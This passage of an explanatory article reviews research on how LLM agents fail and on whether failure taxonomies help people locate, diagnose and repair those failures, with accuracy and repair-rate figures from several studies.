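A developer who read only papers would worry about planning rather than the tool problems emphasized in bug reports. Failures while the agent was carrying out its work made up 77.3% of the GitHub collection and 30.7% of the collection from papers.

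In the researchers' own mapping, 63% of the GitHub failures and 67% of those from papers have no counterpart in MAST. They also examined 50 randomly chosen failures individually and found no counterpart for 39, compared with the 33 predicted by the mapping. The two methods agreed on only 36 of the 50, so the exact percentage is uncertain. MAST clearly omits many tool and infrastructure failures, but it is more detailed about coordination between agents, which it was designed to cover.

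### Why the shares are not failure rates

Of the 1,196 failures collected from GitHub, 315 (26.3%) involved an external tool or API. This percentage is not the share of tool calls that fail, or the share of all failures in use that outside services cause. Calculating those rates would require totals that papers and bug reports don't include, such as the number of tool calls agents made.

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 tool calls, and 30 fail because a service is down. It also writes 100 plans, and 20 are bad. If somebody reports every failure, tool calls account for 60% of the reports and plans for 40%, but only 0.3% of tool calls failed, compared with 20% of plans.

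Uneven reporting distorts the shares further. When a service is down, it produces an error message that a developer can paste into a bug report, but a bad plan may lead to a plausible answer that nobody questions. If developers report all 30 tool failures but only two of the bad plans, planning's share of reported failures falls to about 6%, even though the agent's planning hasn't improved.

The choice of search phrases also affects the result, because words such as "timeout" and "crash" favour failures that produce visible errors. Across the four groups of phrases, the share of failures during execution ranged from 51% to 89%. Li, Bahsoon and Chen still found the gap between papers and GitHub when they left out the ten largest repositories or used only 22 empirical papers, so a few unusual projects did not create it. These checks cannot show whether the gap reflects what goes wrong or what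 people write down, and the researchers warn against treating any of the shares as a measure of how common a failure is.

A list without failure rates can still show a developer what might go wrong, but not which problem to fix first. To decide that, a team can sample its own traces, including those of successful runs, and count how often each kind of step fails.

### Finding the agent and step at fault

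Knowing the categories helps only if someone can find the failure in a trace. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can do this. Its Who&When dataset contains 184 failed runs by 127 teams of agents. For each run, human experts identified the decisive error, defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed.

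The three experts spent about 84 hours on the labels, or 27 minutes per run, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of them. The researchers then had GPT-4o look for the mistake in each trace in three ways: reading the whole trace at once, reading one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly choosing which half contained the mistake. The figures below are averages over short and long runs, with and without the correct answer to the original task.

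| Method | Found the responsible agent | Found the decisive step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Whole trace at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |

The best method for identifying the agent that caused a failure did much better than guessing, but the best method for identifying the decisive step was barely better than guessing. Long traces were especially hard. In runs by Magentic-One, some longer than 100 steps, no method found the decisive step more than 9% of the time. The reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek R1 were not reliably better than GPT-4o.

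The models were more useful for spotting patterns across many runs. All three methods correctly identified the Magentic-One agent that was most often at fault, even though they were frequently wrong about single runs. A developer could use these patterns to choose which agent to improve first, then read individual traces to find out why it fails.

The answer key may also contain errors. The data include 58 Magentic-One runs, apparently the same 58 that Wang, Wen and colleagues examined. They found that a content filter had often crashed the orchestrator and that human labellers had then blamed another agent. A model that correctly blamed the crash would lose marks.

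Bi and colleagues repeated the one-step-at-a-time method with two newer models, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.1. DeepSeek V3.2 found the exact step in 34% to 37% of the shorter runs and 16% to 17% of the Magentic-One runs. It did clearly better than GPT-4o on the shorter runs, but a developer who relied on it would still usually start at the wrong step. Neither of the newer models is still at the frontier.

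### From category names to checks

AgentScope gives the best evidence on whether a list of categories improves diagnosis. Bi and colleagues added failures from their ten categories, in roughly equal numbers, to successful runs. This produced 303 failed runs in which the step and cause of the failure were known. They then compared three ways of having a model diagnose the failures: reading the whole trace without the list, reading it with the list in the prompt, and answering a separate question for each kind of failure.

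For "action mismatch", for example, AgentScope has a model check whether the stated purpose of a step fits the tool call that followed. Other checks cover loops, early stopping and missing information. A final model call then chooses the violation that best explains why the run failed. The ranges cover tests with and without the correct answer to the task.

| Model | Approach | Exact step | Correct category |
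|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Whole trace, no list | 2.1% | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | Whole trace, list in the prompt | 2.1–2.8% | 19.2–20.6% |
| GPT-4o | A separate check for each category | 28.4–30.0% | 41.6–43.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | Whole trace, no list | 2.6–3.3% | Not tested |
| GPT-5.1 | Whole trace, list in the prompt | 2.0–3.6% | 18.2–19.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | A separate check for each category | 29.7–31.4% | 44.9–45.9% |

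Adding the list to the prompt made almost no difference to finding the step. Both versions did so badly that a small benefit could have gone unnoticed, but separate checks did much better. A category seems to help when someone turns it into a specific question about specific evidence.

The test favoured AgentScope in two ways. The researchers used the same ten categories to create the failures and design the checks. They also counted a classification as correct if any of a method's predicted categories matched, which can reward a method that predicts several.

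On the independent Who&When data, AgentScope had a clear advantage with GPT-4o but little or none with GPT-5.1. In the shorter runs, GPT-5.1 found the exact step 25.4% of the time with AgentScope and 25.4% to 26.2% of the time when it read the steps one by one. This is partly because Who&When usually marks the first mistake, while AgentScope looks for the most consequential one. The checks take from about 25 seconds for a four-step trace to more than 12 minutes and 242 model calls for a 120-step trace.

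Microsoft built AgentRx on a similar principle. It generates checks from an agent's tool descriptions and a company's rules, such as a ban on deleting data without the user's confirmation. It applies each check only at the relevant steps and records the evidence for every violation. A model then uses this record and the nine categories to pick the first error the run could not recover from.

AgentRx was more accurate than prompting a model directly on 115 failed runs that people had labelled, by 23.6 percentage points at identifying the step where a run failed and by 22.9% at identifying the cause. The final model received the categories and the record together, so the experiment does not show how much the categories contributed. AgentScope's results suggest that most of the gain came from the checks.

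### Does a diagnosis lead to a repair?

Labelling a failure correctly is of little use if the agent fails again. *AgentDebug* describes a program that looks for the root cause of a failure, using categories such as memory, planning and action, and gives the agent corrective feedback. The program was tested on AgentErrorBench, a set of labelled failures from a simulated household, a simulated shop and general research questions. It was 24% more accurate than the strongest baseline at getting the whole diagnosis right and 17% more accurate at finding the step that caused the failure.

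Its feedback raised task success by 26% in relative terms. That could mean a rise from 20% to about 25% or from 50% to 63%, so the figure does not show how many more tasks the agents completed. It also does not show how much of the gain came from the categories rather than from detailed feedback of any kind.

*CUADebug* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides a clearer comparison. It lists 30 detailed types of failure, such as misreading the screen or clicking the wrong button, for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. For 144 failed runs by Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the researchers restored the computer to its state shortly before the error and let the agent try again with different kinds of guidance.

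| Guidance for the second attempt | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Record of the earlier steps only | 20 of 144 (13.9%) |
| The agent's own diagnosis | 22 of 144 (15.3%) |
| A diagnostic program's report | 41 of 144 (28.5%) |
| The program's report and its memory of earlier failures | 43 of 144 (29.9%) |
| A person's diagnosis | 46 of 144 (31.9%) |

The program's report doubled the number of successful repairs, but the agent's own diagnosis barely helped. Across all 361 tasks, including those the agent had completed the first time, the success rate was 68.1% with the program's report and memory and 61.8% for a second attempt without a diagnosis. The conditions differed in the form of guidance, and a person had chosen where most of the second attempts began. In a more controlled version, the success rate was 25.7% with the full program and 12.5% without a diagnosis.

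These gains came even though the labels were often imprecise. In its best result on Claude's failed runs, the program named both the exact step and the exact failure type in only 19.4% of cases. A slightly wrong diagnosis can still help the agent find the problem. But 98 of the 144 tasks failed again even with a person's diagnosis, so knowing the cause was often not enough.

### Tests that run while the agent works

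*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) tested repairs made before the agent delivered its answer. In each task, an agent used tools to collect figures and then reported a total. Ordinary code recalculated the total from the tools' results and checked that the agent had made every required call. If either check failed, the scaffold sent the agent back to its last fact-gathering step to continue from there.

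| What the agent received after a failed check | Failed runs repaired |
|---|---|
| Nothing new, only another attempt | 16% |
| An instruction to check its work | 36% |
| The name of the failed check, without any values | 45% |
| The finding, with values | 36% |
| An instruction to use the calculator | 28% |

An agent can succeed on a second try by luck, so it is essential to compare any fix with plain retries. Naming the failed check repaired 25 of 55 runs (45%), well above the 16% attributable to luck. Across all 120 runs, it raised success from 52% to 73% without turning any correct answers into wrong ones.

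The name itself may have added little. A general instruction to check the work repaired about 20 runs, and a difference of five runs is too small to show whether the name helped. Giving the agent the recalculated values did not help more, although they often included the right answer. The main benefit probably came from detecting the error reliably and making the agent recheck its work.

This is the best support for including tests in shared lists, as ICML's workshop asks contributors to do. Together the two checks caught 96% of the failures in the runs Dubey used to design them and 93% in 120 later runs, with no false alarms in either set. They work because the correct total can be calculated from the tool results with arithmetic. No simple calculation can test whether a travel itinerary suits its user, so many entries in a list could not have a test this dependable.

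### Lessons that arrive at the wrong time

A list can also serve as a memory that helps one agent avoid another's failures. Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *Sentry* that pasting the lessons into an agent's standing instructions, the obvious way to use them, can make the agent worse.

A typical lesson is "if repeated searches return nothing relevant, broaden the query". This is good advice for a stuck agent, but an agent that always has it in context must decide at every step whether it applies. In one run in a simulated online shop, an agent with such lessons in context found a matching product but kept comparing alternatives and never bought it.

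The researchers measured this effect with Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. When the agent could already retrieve lessons as needed, also keeping a fixed set of the same lessons in the context lowered its average score in the shop from 0.364 to 0.296. Removing the lessons about failures from another memory system, ACE, raised its score from 0.335 to 0.391. Memory still helped overall, since an agent without any scored 0.186.

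Sentry stores the lessons outside the context. A model monitors the agent's last five steps, and when it detects a loop or an unsupported claim, it retrieves at most five lessons about that kind of failure. It saves a new lesson only after confirming, without access to the task's final score, that the agent has recovered. On new tasks in the shop, agents with Sentry scored 0.495.

Ji and colleagues also paused agents at 200 points where Sentry was about to intervene, then continued each run both with and without its help. The agent overcame the immediate problem in 60.5% of cases with help and 33.5% without it. The final score was higher with help in 74 pairs, lower in 25 and the same in 101. This is good evidence that timely guidance works, but the guidance included Sentry's general instructions as well as the stored lessons.

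The researchers used these lessons in the same simulated environments the lessons came from. A lesson from one company's refund agent might not suit another company's tools or policies. Still, the result is a strong reason not to copy a public list of failures into an agent's prompt. It would be better to connect each entry to a check and show the agent the entry only when that check fails.

### Bias, ageing and overlap

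Public lists favour newsworthy failures over routine ones such as a broken software update. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) studied 385 faults from 40 popular open-source projects. Mismatched data formats caused 28.0% of them, and changes in the software the projects depended on caused 21.9%. The list of seven failure modes has no obvious place for a changed dependency.

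GitHub is biased too, as the comparison with papers shows, and Shah and colleagues examined only Python projects with more than 1,000 stars. People who compile these lists can reduce the bias by drawing on news, papers, bug reports and anonymous submissions, and by stating where each entry came from. They would still lack the denominators needed to calculate failure rates.

Lists also become outdated as models improve, but some parts do so faster than others. Li, Bahsoon and Chen settled their categories before applying them to 12 newer studies, published up to September 2026. Of the 69 failures in those studies, 68 fitted an existing type. The 65 types include catch-all labels for failures with unclear details, which makes a match more likely, but the result still suggests that agents have not started failing in entirely new ways.

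Failure frequencies go out of date much faster. In the MAST data, changing from CodeLlama to Qwen nearly eliminated task derailment. Statistical alarms can also fail when the model changes. Dubey calibrated one on a Qwen model and applied it to a Llama model, where it ranked failed runs above healthy ones 52.7% of the time, barely better than chance. Recalibrating it raised the figure to 88.5%. The arithmetic checks needed no adjustment and caught all 110 of the Llama model's failures, with no false alarms on its ten correct runs. Lists should therefore include dates for their frequencies and fixes, though good tests may stay useful for longer.

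Overlapping categories are a problem mainly when they lead to different repairs. Of the 771 GitHub failures in which an agent was carrying out an action, 61% had causes outside the agent, such as an unavailable service. Li, Bahsoon and Chen looked at 50 of the 771 and found a visible fix for 17. Ten of those 17 had outside causes, and developers fixed all ten outside the agent. The agent had caused the other seven, and developers fixed four of them by changing the agent itself.

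Seventeen cases is a small sample, but Dubey's repair experiments support the same conclusion. When an agent had drifted from its goal, trying again helped in four of five runs. When a tool was broken, trying again did not help, because the second attempt returned the same broken result. A list that separates the agent's mistakes from faults in its tools is therefore more useful than one that divides symptoms more finely, even if some cases remain ambiguous.

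Teams can also tick off items on a list without fixing the problem. A team might tick "prompt injection" after adding a warning to the agent's instructions, although the agent can still read private files and send email. Wu's 67 checks that ran no code and always passed show that automated checks can be misleading too. A tick would be more reliable if teams first tried each item's test on a deliberate fault, as Wu now does. This takes longer, so teams would need to choose the items that matter for their agent instead of testing all 65 types.

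### What developers think of a list

None of these experiments compared developers who used a public list with developers who did not. Cemri and colleagues used MAST to guide their own repairs of two systems, but nobody repaired the same systems without it. Li, Bahsoon and Chen say they have not yet tested whether their labels lead to better results than starting from the symptoms alone.

The closest evidence is a survey in which Shah and colleagues asked 145 practitioners to rate the 34 fault types in their taxonomy. The average relevance rating was 3.97 out of 5, and 122 respondents wrote that the taxonomy broadly reflected their experience. One called it "a helpful mental model". These answers show that the categories seem realistic to people who build agents, but they don't show that anyone found or fixed a fault faster. People may also readily agree that a fault is relevant when a survey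 describes it to them.

One practitioner wanted the taxonomy to have a clearer category for output that has the right format but is logically wrong. Others mentioned poor coordination between agents and work that stalls while waiting for a person's approval. The taxonomy gives these problems too little weight, perhaps because it came from bug reports. An agent that reports a wrong total does not crash, so the error may never be reported as a bug.

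A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could give two groups of developers the same failing agents and the same time limit for repairing them, but give only one group a list. They would run every repaired agent many times on new tasks and compare the success rates, the side effects of the repairs and the time each group took. A third group, advised only to read the trace carefully, would show whether the list did more than make people look again. Dubey's results suggest that this group could do nearly as well as the group with the list.
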